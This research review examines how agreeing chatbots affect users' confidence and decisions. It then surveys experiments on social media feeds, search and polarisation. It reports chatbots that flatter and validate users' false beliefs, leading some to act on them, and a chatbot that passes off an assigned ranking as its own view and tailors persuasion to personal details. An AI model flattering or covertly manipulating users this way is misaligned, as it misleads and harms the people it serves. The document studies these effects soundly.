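None of these experiments had people talk to a friend, but Ibrahim and colleagues collected some relevant evidence. They asked 228 people to describe a situation they wanted advice on and to rate what they would want from either someone close to them or an AI. People placed much more weight on emotional support when it came from the person, by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and on validation and recognition of their strengths, by about two thirds. In the three-week study, even those with the agreeing chatbot felt very slightly more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. These results support Tappin's suspicion that people go to friends to feel validated.

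However, a good friend may make someone feel understood without telling them they are right, and a friend who knows the other party to a quarrel can supply facts that no chatbot has. An experiment could have people with a real conflict talk to either a chatbot or a friend of their choice, and measure how often friends agree with people who are in the wrong. The result might not hold for long. Tappin points out that as chatbots spread, the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot too.

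The no-chatbot group in the three-week study comes closest to the comparison he asks for, because its members went on with their usual lives, including time with friends. But they only filled in surveys at the start and end, and had no chatbot conversations after which to rate their certainty. The main results on humility and self-ratings compare the agreeing chatbot with the neutral one, so they show what agreement adds to a conversation with an AI, but not how three weeks of such conversations affect a person's confidence.

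| Study | Compared with | Confidence with the agreeing or default chatbot | Measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | Certainty higher by 4.04 points with instructions to agree | None |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | A chatbot that condemns the user | More "in the right" by 1.04 points out of 7 | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot | No significant difference in certainty | None |
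| Naveed and Fain | A franker chatbot | No significant difference in the rise | None for the policy questions |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Up 5.4 points, while the random group fell 56.8 | Whether people found the rule |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Higher with the default chatbot | Correct answers on some tasks |

The table leaves out the imagined quarrels, but the forum's verdict provides a rough standard of accuracy for them. The chatbot's endorsement moved people away from that verdict, so if the forum was right, it made them less accurate as well as surer. The forum heard only one side of each quarrel and could be wrong, but its readers had no reason to please the writer.

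### Confidence that doesn't come from agreement

People can also leave a conversation too sure of something because the answer was long and well written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers to test questions were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

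Here the user misjudges the chatbot rather than themselves, which can happen even when they have no opinion for it to agree with. In practice, the two mistakes would be hard to tell apart. The baker's chatbot gave her several paragraphs and a margin worked out to the cent, and an equally polished case against the lease might have impressed her nearly as much. Polish can't explain the results of the political experiments, though, because the disagreeing chatbots ran on the same models and presumably wrote just as well, yet they made people less certain.

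Help from an AI can make people more accurate and still leave them too sure of how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use an AI. Participants scored about three points higher than a reference population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. This is overestimation in Moore and Healy's sense, which the study could establish because the problems had correct answers.

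People can become more confident by talking a question over, as they did even with Naveed and Fain's frank chatbot, and some of that added confidence may be justified. Tappin describes an experiment on crime rates and vaccine safety in which people who explored the subject with ChatGPT ended up with beliefs that were more accurate than those of people who did no research, and about as accurate as those of people who searched the internet.

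Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who talked to their default chatbot were more confident that they had made the best decision than people who had no chatbot. They were also more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. At least part of the added confidence may therefore have been warranted, even though the chatbot slanted its arguments towards what people already wanted to do. Determining whether confidence rose by more than accuracy would require a measure of calibration, which two separate averages don't provide.

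## Does an agreeing chatbot change what people decide?

Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's decisions as well as their certainty, and compared those decisions with ones made without a chatbot. Most of the default chatbot's arguments supported what people were already inclined to do, but on average it moved their choices away from that inclination.

### Thirty decisions and a first leaning

The researchers recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decision tasks from a set of thirty. The set came from an earlier study by other economists, which kept Conlon and Schwardmann from picking tasks likely to produce a particular result. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how many dull counting jobs to do at 25 cents each. Most tasks could affect participants' pay, typically by a few dollars.

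After reading a task, participants said which of two ways they were leaning, such as toward putting more into savings or more into the fund. They then decided without a chat on about a third of their tasks, after talking to the default chatbot on another third, and after talking to a more sycophantic chatbot on the rest. The more sycophantic chatbot had an extra instruction to make participants feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted about three minutes and began with a prepared message, which participants could edit, telling the chatbot which way they leaned.

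Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards the higher option chose amounts about one standard deviation above those who leaned towards the lower one. A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices on a task were spread. The default chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though it gave 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them. Pushing everyone further in the direction they already favoured would have widened the gap. Instead, both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. For example, if the two groups would have put $650 and $350 into the fund without the chatbot, they would put in about $620 and $380 with it.

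77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's arguments favoured the user's leaning, compared with 62% of the default's. Unlike the default, it hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups, so the extra agreement did affect choices. But the gap was still an estimated 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, and the margin of error makes a widening of more than about 0.04 unlikely.

The 0.22 figure probably overstates the narrowing. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and someone already leaning towards "yes" can't move past "yes", so any change of mind on those tasks brings the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices on those three tasks, the narrowing fell to about 0.13, which was still too large for chance to explain easily.

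The estimates pointed towards narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest exception was a question about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the gap widened, but one such result among thirty tasks could easily be chance. Narrowing was weakest on the moral tasks, at 0.07, which chance could explain. The difference between moral and other tasks could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that moral decisions are an exception, but its evidence of narrowing is weaker for them.

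The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap, although 82.3% of 249 surveyed experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields had predicted that it would widen it. The survey had just asked them how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have made them expect more damage from it. Most of the experts who correctly predicted narrowing seem to have been wrong about the cause. They expected flattery to put people off their first idea, in which case more flattery should have narrowed the gap further, but it did the opposite.

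### How users could discount the slant

To explain the result, Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model in which users expect a chatbot to take their side and correct for it. Suppose Ana thinks she should put $700 into the stock fund and Ben thinks he should put in $300. The chatbot's information points to $500, but it shifts its advice $50 towards each user's view, so it suggests $550 to Ana and $450 to Ben. Both expect this shift and undo it, which gives them each $500. If they weigh this figure equally with their own first view, Ana invests $600 and Ben $400. The gap between them halves, just as it would if the chatbot had suggested $500 to both.

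Now suppose the chatbot slants its advice by $150 while they still expect $50. It suggests $650 and $350, they correct these to $600 and $400, and they end up investing $650 and $350. The gap has narrowed by only $100. In the model, this happened with the more sycophantic chatbot, which was more slanted than the products people were used to.

Naive users have a similar problem with an ordinary chatbot. If Ana and Ben expected no slant at all, they would take $550 and $450 at face value and invest $625 and $375. The general rule is

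change in the gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap],

where w is the weight that users give to the advice, here one half. The gap narrows unless the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap. For Ana and Ben it would have to exceed $200. For two people whose first views were only $40 apart, anything over $20 would drive them further apart. Naive users can therefore still converge, and sophisticated ones can diverge if a chatbot is much more slanted than they expect.

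In the model, the chatbot has useful information of its own, and users can correct for the slant in it. Neither assumption holds in every conversation. The chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle had little information beyond the user's own guess, and the suspicious user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations couldn't recover the evidence that a flattering chatbot withheld.

Some of the experimental evidence supports the idea that information from the chatbot made people's choices more alike. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, gave a larger share of opposing arguments or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. They didn't converge more when people spent longer chatting, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. These are correlations within the experiment, since the researchers didn't randomly assign people to hear more facts.

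The evidence that people discounted the slant is weaker. People who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the frequent users had learned from experience what to expect. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may instead give AI advice more weight (a larger w), which also produces more convergence in the model.

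Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced convergence from 0.26 to 0.03 among frequent users, but only from 0.10 to 0.03 among the others. Under the model, the two drops should have been equal if the groups differed only in how much slant they expected. The results therefore fit a difference in how much weight the groups gave the chatbot's advice better than a difference in naivety, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either. If weight is the better explanation, experience with chatbots may make people more responsive to both good and bad advice without making them better at spotting a slant.

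### Was the added confidence warranted?

After each decision, participants rated how certain they were that their choice was within a small margin of the best one. Seven of the thirty tasks had a correct answer, so the researchers could also measure errors on those. The table shows the differences from deciding without a chat, in standard deviations, after adjusting for variation between tasks and between participants.

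| Outcome | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors on tasks with a correct answer | 0.12 lower | 0.04 lower, could be chance |
| Certainty on tasks with a correct answer | 0.14 higher | 0.17 higher |
| Certainty on the other tasks | 0.12 higher | 0.19 higher |
| Gap between opposite-leaning people in which side they thought was right | 0.05 smaller, could be chance | 0.12 larger |

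With the default chatbot, certainty and accuracy both rose, so some of the added confidence was probably warranted. The 0.14 and the 0.12 can't be compared directly, because one is relative to the spread of people's certainty ratings and the other to the spread of their errors.

Calibration could have improved or worsened. Suppose participants without a chatbot were 60% certain on average and right 50% of the time. If the chatbot raised their certainty to 64% and their accuracy to 55%, their overconfidence would fall from 10 points to 9. If accuracy rose only to 52%, overconfidence would grow to 12 points. Both outcomes are compatible with smaller errors and higher certainty. The paper's tables don't include how often answers fell within the margin, so we can't tell from them which happened.

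The more sycophantic chatbot is more concerning. People became at least as certain as they did with the default chatbot, but their accuracy improved only about a third as much. However, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and most of it disappears in a simpler analysis that doesn't adjust for differences between tasks and people.

The result is firmer for tasks without a correct answer, where users' certainty rose clearly more with the more sycophantic chatbot, even though it stated fewer facts and a smaller share of its arguments went against the user. A decision about how much to give a stranger can't be scored, but it's hard to see what would have justified the extra certainty.

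That chatbot also made people with opposite leanings disagree more strongly about which side the best answer lay on, but their choices were no further apart than without a chat. For example, a person can become surer that more than half of her money belongs in the fund without putting any more into it. So in this experiment, added agreement distorted people's confidence, but on average that distortion didn't affect their decisions.

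The baker's situation differs from the experiment in ways that could matter. Participants had formed their leanings moments earlier, had little to lose and talked to the chatbot for about three minutes, while she had her own plan and discussed it with the chatbot for a week. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in areas closer to people's identities, such as politics and conflicts between groups. The experiment also compared using a chatbot with deciding alone, so, as Tappin's argument about baselines implies, it doesn't show whether a friend would have helped more.

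### Rare cases in 1.5 million conversations

An average can also hide rare but serious failures. The experiment included about 10,000 conversations, so if one in a thousand had gone badly wrong, those ten would barely have changed the average. Such cases are easier to find in a much larger collection, and Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

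One AI model removed conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, for three kinds of potential distortion: in the user's beliefs, in moral judgements the user handed over to the AI, and in actions the user handed over to it. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level.

The most common severe rating was for the potential for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for moral judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for false beliefs.

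The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate understates the risk for someone asking about her marriage.

In the conversations with a moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, the AI seldom invented facts. More often it validated what the user already thought, or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. Most of these conversations escalated, with the user building further claims on each confirmation. Conversations in which people handed moral judgements or actions over to the AI mostly stayed at a steady level.

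The finding on escalation applies only to conversations that the AI model had already rated as moderate or severe, so it doesn't mean that most chats with Claude escalate. It's also approximate, because an AI model judged escalation from summaries of groups of similar conversations, and a group summarized as escalating may have included some conversations that didn't.

Sharma and colleagues explain the word "potential" with the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. This gives the doctor an opportunity to mislead, but harm depends on what the doctor does with it. Similarly, a severe rating means that a conversation could easily have distorted someone's judgement, but the person may have ignored the reply, checked it with someone else or already held the belief just as firmly.

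To find actual harm, the researchers looked for users who acted on a false belief or expressed regret. They found signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted moral judgements. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm, because the researchers also searched moderate cases for harm.

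The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. But mistakes by the AI rater could have made them too high. Wrongly flagging one in 2,000 harmless conversations would by itself produce a rate of about 0.05%. The study also had no comparison group, so even when a case was identified correctly, we can't know what the person would have done without Claude.

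Users who had sent messages drafted by the AI often regretted it soon afterwards, but most of those who had acted on false beliefs, sometimes by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, kept believing them. A company that relies on complaints to learn of harm would therefore tend to hear about the regretted messages and miss the false beliefs.

### Arguments fitted to the person

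Chatbots increasingly have information about their users, and this can affect decisions even when the chatbot's recommendation stays the same. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) reports an experiment with 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot and then ranked them again. The researchers used real figures but hid the companies' names, and they chose companies for which any of the six possible rankings was defensible.

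The chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and presented it as its own judgement. For half of the participants, it tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values. For a separately chosen half, it matched its writing style to their personality. The company facts and the order of the argument stayed the same throughout.

Among people who heard arguments tailored to their circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who didn't hear them. They also moved closer to the chatbot's ranking. Matching the writing style had no reliable effect. The tailored arguments didn't detectably change how people rated the quality of the chatbot's responses, its trustworthiness or the correctness of its ranking. But people reported feeling more influenced, so they seem to have noticed the effect without resisting it.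 A company that monitored only users' ratings of its chatbot would probably have missed the change in their decisions.

This is consistent with the idea that users discount a slant they expect. Participants didn't know that the chatbot's ranking had been assigned in advance, so they had no particular reason to correct for it. In the terms of Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the slant was unfamiliar.

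The result also has limitations. The choices were hypothetical, and tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely participants said they would be to invest in each company, so some of the changes in ranking may have reflected only a slight preference between similar options. Rahman and colleagues also had no group that ranked the companies twice without a chatbot, so they can't say how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

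The chatbot in this study was persuading people rather than agreeing with them, since only 14.6% of participants had started with the same ranking as the chatbot. But a sycophantic chatbot could use the same personal details to agree with people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a chatbot a profile of its user made it agree inappropriately more often. If it also used the profile to choose its arguments, it might tell the baker that a subscription service suits someone with her early hours and young family. Nobody has yet tested whether tailored agreement changes decisions more than ordinary agreement does.

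### What turns a false belief into damage

How much harm a distorted belief causes depends partly on the decision it affects. On the numbers used earlier, the baker's lease would cost her €60,000 if the service failed and earn her €30,000 if it worked. The evidence supported a chance of success of about 51%, so signing would lose her

0.49 × €60,000 − 0.51 × €30,000 = €14,100 on average.

If all the amounts were ten times larger, she would still need a two-thirds chance to justify signing, but the same mistake would cost her €141,000.

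Whether she can reverse the decision can matter even more. Suppose the lease let her leave after three months at a total cost of €10,000. Signing would then be worthwhile at any chance of success above 25%, and at 51% it would earn her €10,400 on average. The chatbot's praise would still have made her just as overconfident, but it wouldn't have led her to the wrong decision.

A break clause helps only if she is willing to use it. If she explains away three months of poor orders, perhaps with the chatbot's help, she will stay and lose the full €60,000. This is why the continued belief reported by Sharma and colleagues is worrying. Some of the actions in their transcripts, such as sending a message to a former partner, were also difficult to undo.

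Asking someone else gives the baker another chance to catch her mistake before it costs her money. If her accountant had an even chance of talking her out of the lease, the average cost of her error would fall from €14,100 to about €7,000. The accountant is most valuable when the decision can't be reversed, because later evidence will come too late. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study suggests that an agreeing chatbot may weaken this protection.

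None of these studies varied the stakes, the chance to back out or access to another adviser, so the size of these effects in practice is unknown. An experiment could give people a choice with real money at risk, let only some of them reverse it, and compare their losses with and without an agreeable chatbot.

### The test in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems because of how they affect decisions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers companies that put such a system on the market and anyone who uses one. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

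The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

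The baker's case might satisfy the condition about harm, since €60,000 is a large loss for a small business. It is harder to show that she would have decided differently without the chatbot. Researchers can estimate an average effect by comparing groups, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, but nobody can observe what one baker would have done otherwise. Her messages might help if they showed that she had planned to stay in her old kitchen until the chatbot praised the idea of leaving.

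The biggest obstacle is probably the word "purposefully". The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and agreement that emerged as a side effect of preference training may be none of these. A company need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour, because the article covers effects as well as aims. Under the Act's introductory recitals, it need not have intended the harm either. The case would still be stronger against a company that knew flattery was leading customers into bad decisions and increased it to keep them subscribed.

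Rahman and colleagues' chatbot comes closer to meeting the condition about technique, because it presented an assigned ranking as its own opinion and used personal details to argue for it. It also changed what people chose, but it caused no significant harm because no money was at stake and every ranking was defensible. A regulator would have a much better case against a broker who used the same method to sell customers an unsuitable investment, especially if internal documents showed that the broker had chosen the recommendation before the conversation began.

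## Do personalised feeds and search results drive people further apart?

Before chatbots became common, critics had similar worries about social media feeds and search engines. They feared that people would mostly see opinions they already held, and that this would cause belief polarisation, in which people who already disagree move further apart. Researchers have since run experiments on tens of thousands of users. Most found it much easier to change what people see than what they think, and the clearest shift in opinion was different from the one critics had described.

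### Polarisation without an algorithm

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, had 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and one finding that they didn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and said afterwards that it held that view more strongly.

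It's less clear that anyone's attitude changed. The students had reported how much they thought their views had changed, which isn't the same as rating those views before and after. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) used both measures and found polarisation mainly in people's reports of their own change. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) gave people evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. Supporters and opponents tended to move in the same direction, towards the evidence they had read. So people may judge unwelcome evidence harshly and still give it some weight.

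People can move apart even when they reason well. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, show that two people can apply Bayes' rule to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions if they differ in a background belief that affects what the evidence means.

Suppose Maya is 60% sure that her town's new incinerator is safe, and Tom is 40% sure. The council then announces that it is safe. An honest council would say so with probability 0.8 if the incinerator were safe and 0.2 if it weren't. For a council with something to hide, the two figures are reversed, because it only bothers to reassure people when there is a problem. Maya is 90% sure that the council is honest, so for her the probability of the announcement is

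0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the incinerator is safe, and 0.26 if it isn't.

That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, which raises her from 60% to 81%. Tom is 90% sure that the council is hiding something, so his ratio is the inverse and he falls from 40% to 19%. One announcement has widened the gap between them from 20 points to 62.

Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that a rational person's views can drift in a direction she could have predicted. In one example, someone sees a string of letters with gaps and judges whether any word fits. Finding a word proves that one exists, but failing to find one is hard to interpret. Suppose half the strings have a solution, and she finds it half the time when there is one. After a failed search, the correct probability that a word exists is one third, which would keep her average confidence across many puzzles at 50%. If she can't tell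 how much her failure should count, and her confidence drops only to 45%, her average rises to 59%.

Dorst argues that a cautious response like this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, though one could also call it a mistake. Looking for flaws in an argument is a similar kind of search. Two people who each look harder for flaws in the other side's case than in their own would drift apart even if they read the same newspaper. So polarisation among a platform's users doesn't show that the platform caused it.

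### From a click to a narrower choice

A recommender system is the software that picks and orders the items in a feed. Suppose one shows Leo 100 posts about a planned tram line, 50 for it and 50 against. He clicks on 6% of the posts in favour and 4% of the posts against, which makes three clicks to two. The software infers that he prefers posts in favour, and ranks the next batch so that he sees 60 for and 40 against. He clicks at the same rates as before, but because he has more favourable posts to choose from, 69% of his clicks now go to them. The third batch is 69% favourable, and so on:

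odds of a favourable post after n rounds = 1:1 × 1.5^n.

After five rounds, 88% of the posts favour the tram. By the same arithmetic, hard preference training turned a 60% preference for agreement into an 88% one.

Leo's taste hasn't changed in this example. The feed would polarise him only if what he read also made him keener on the tram, perhaps because he took the posts as a fair sample of local opinion. He would then click more selectively, and the feed would narrow faster.

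The process stops early if the software fills three slots in ten with an even mix of both sides, regardless of what Leo has clicked on. The favourable share then settles at about 69%.

Real feeds seem to have stopped well short of showing people only like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from ones on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, so a lot of the content from like-minded sources was presumably not political, such as holiday photos.

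The ranking software wasn't responsible for most of this sorting, because most of what people saw depended on the friends and groups they had already chosen. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that in one experiment, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the content in participants' ranked feeds and 48.1% in chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. The share from the other side was also slightly higher in the ranked feeds, at 20.7% compared with 18.7%.

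### Turning the ranking off

The chronological feeds were part of experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But their opinions on issues, political knowledge and affective polarisation (dislike of the other party) did not change significantly.

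In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues ranked all content from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of half the participants for three months. On a typical day, these people saw 92 items from like-minded sources instead of 143. Much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, and the share from sources on the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. These participants also became slightly more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

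None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. Other changes to people's feeds also had no detectable effect on attitudes. Iyer describes an experiment in which removing all reshared posts from Facebook feeds made no significant difference to polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect from removing political ads for six weeks before the election.

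These results have drawn several objections. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the chronological-feed experiment, the comparison group therefore saw an unusually restrained version of the ranked feed. This mostly undermines the finding about untrustworthy sources, but it also makes the results on attitudes weaker evidence about the effects of Facebook's normal ranking.

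Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked internal documents, criticised the timing. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported her as saying that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would also flood a chronological feed. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own study, which for ethical reasons reduced like-minded content but never increased it. They note that adding such content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them.

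### Turning the ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that tested the effects of switching a ranked feed on and off. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. That summer, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on one or the other, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. X had no part in the study.

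Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Of the users who switched, 25.2% said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

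Switching the ranking off had no measurable effect. If it had reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have moved 0.12 standard deviations the other way. The estimate was 0.02 in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of less than 0.05. This comparison also included about three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain the missing effect. Party loyalty and affective polarisation didn't change significantly in either direction.

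The difference probably arose because people started following new accounts. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed and less than half as many by news organisations. Among users who had switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers looked for, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't switched. Following an account also puts its posts in the chronological feed. The researchers found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in the switchers' chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher. Someone who had used the ranked feed for years would probably have followed such accounts already, and turning the ranking off wouldn't remove them.

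The two groups of users might also have differed to begin with. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were somewhat older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences they didn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

X's ranking showed conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans, so the shift on X also wasn't an echo effect, which would push Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, 9.3% were conservative in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological one, so in this respect the ranking exposed them to slightly more of the other side. The exception was activists' posts, where the ranking favoured each user's own side.

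Still, a shared tilt can widen the gap between two groups if only one responds to it. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved, so the two sides may have grown further apart on these issues. The sample was too small to test this reliably. The direction of the tilt may also be specific to this platform at the time of the study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the ranking promoted whatever was engaging, which happened to be conservative in that setting.

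### Slanted videos and hostile posts

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed many things about a feed at once. Two other teams controlled the content more closely.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish between filter bubbles, in which a system keeps recommending the same side, and rabbit holes, in which the recommendations grow more extreme. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage. Viewers watched a first video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all, which took about 23 minutes on average. For some viewers, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were split evenly between the two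 sides.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Opinions hardly changed. Across three experiments, only two effects on policy views were clear, both in the same experiment, and they were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a fourth experiment, on rabbit holes, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and which sequence they saw made no detectable difference. YouTube's real recommendations on these topics didn't become more extreme.

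The experiments, with 8,883 participants in all, were sensitive enough to detect some persuasion, since moderates' views shifted slightly depending on which side the first video took. But half an hour is a short time, and the recommendations depended on the last video rather than the viewer's history, so a loop like Leo's couldn't build up over weeks. Liu and colleagues also say they can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group.

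In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied hostility instead of agreement. They wrote a browser extension that re-sorted people's X feeds as they loaded, using a language model to find political posts that expressed things like hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The study had 1,256 participants during the 2024 election campaign, and such posts made up about a tenth of their feeds. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

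In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a week, so people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), their feelings towards the other party were 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group's. In a parallel experiment, the extension raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%, and feelings became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not in the survey after the study ended.

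About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

| Study | What changed | For how long | Effect on views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None significant |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | None measurable |
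| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, on X | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, on X | 7 weeks | None significant |
| Liu and colleagues | Three like-minded recommendations in four, instead of two | About 23 minutes | Mostly none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down 91% or up 23% | 7 days | Feelings 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |

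These results are compatible. Guess and colleagues turned off a feed that people had already used for years, and doing the same on X also had no effect. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less like-minded content but left most of the hostility, with uncivil posts falling only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, a much smaller cut than the one Piccardi and colleagues made. The X and reranking experiments can differ on affective polarisation because they tested different changes. X's ranking changed the whole mix of posts, including more entertainment, while the browser extension targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike each other.

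Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. That fits their explanation, although quitting also changes much else about how someone spends the day.

### The narrow search effect

A search engine can return one-sided results without any data about the user, because the user's beliefs may shape the query. Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied this in 21 experiments with 9,906 people, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They asked participants for their views on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then what search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, as "caffeine health risks" does. People's terms tended to lean towards what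 they already believed, though the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24.

When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm a belief. The pattern was almost as strong when those people were excluded.

The researchers randomly assigned people one of two opposite terms to type into Google, to measure the effect of the results. Afterwards, beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The wording alone didn't cause this, since beliefs didn't differ in another group that saw identical results under different search terms.

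The effect extended to a small decision. In the Netherlands, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about the benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about the risks.

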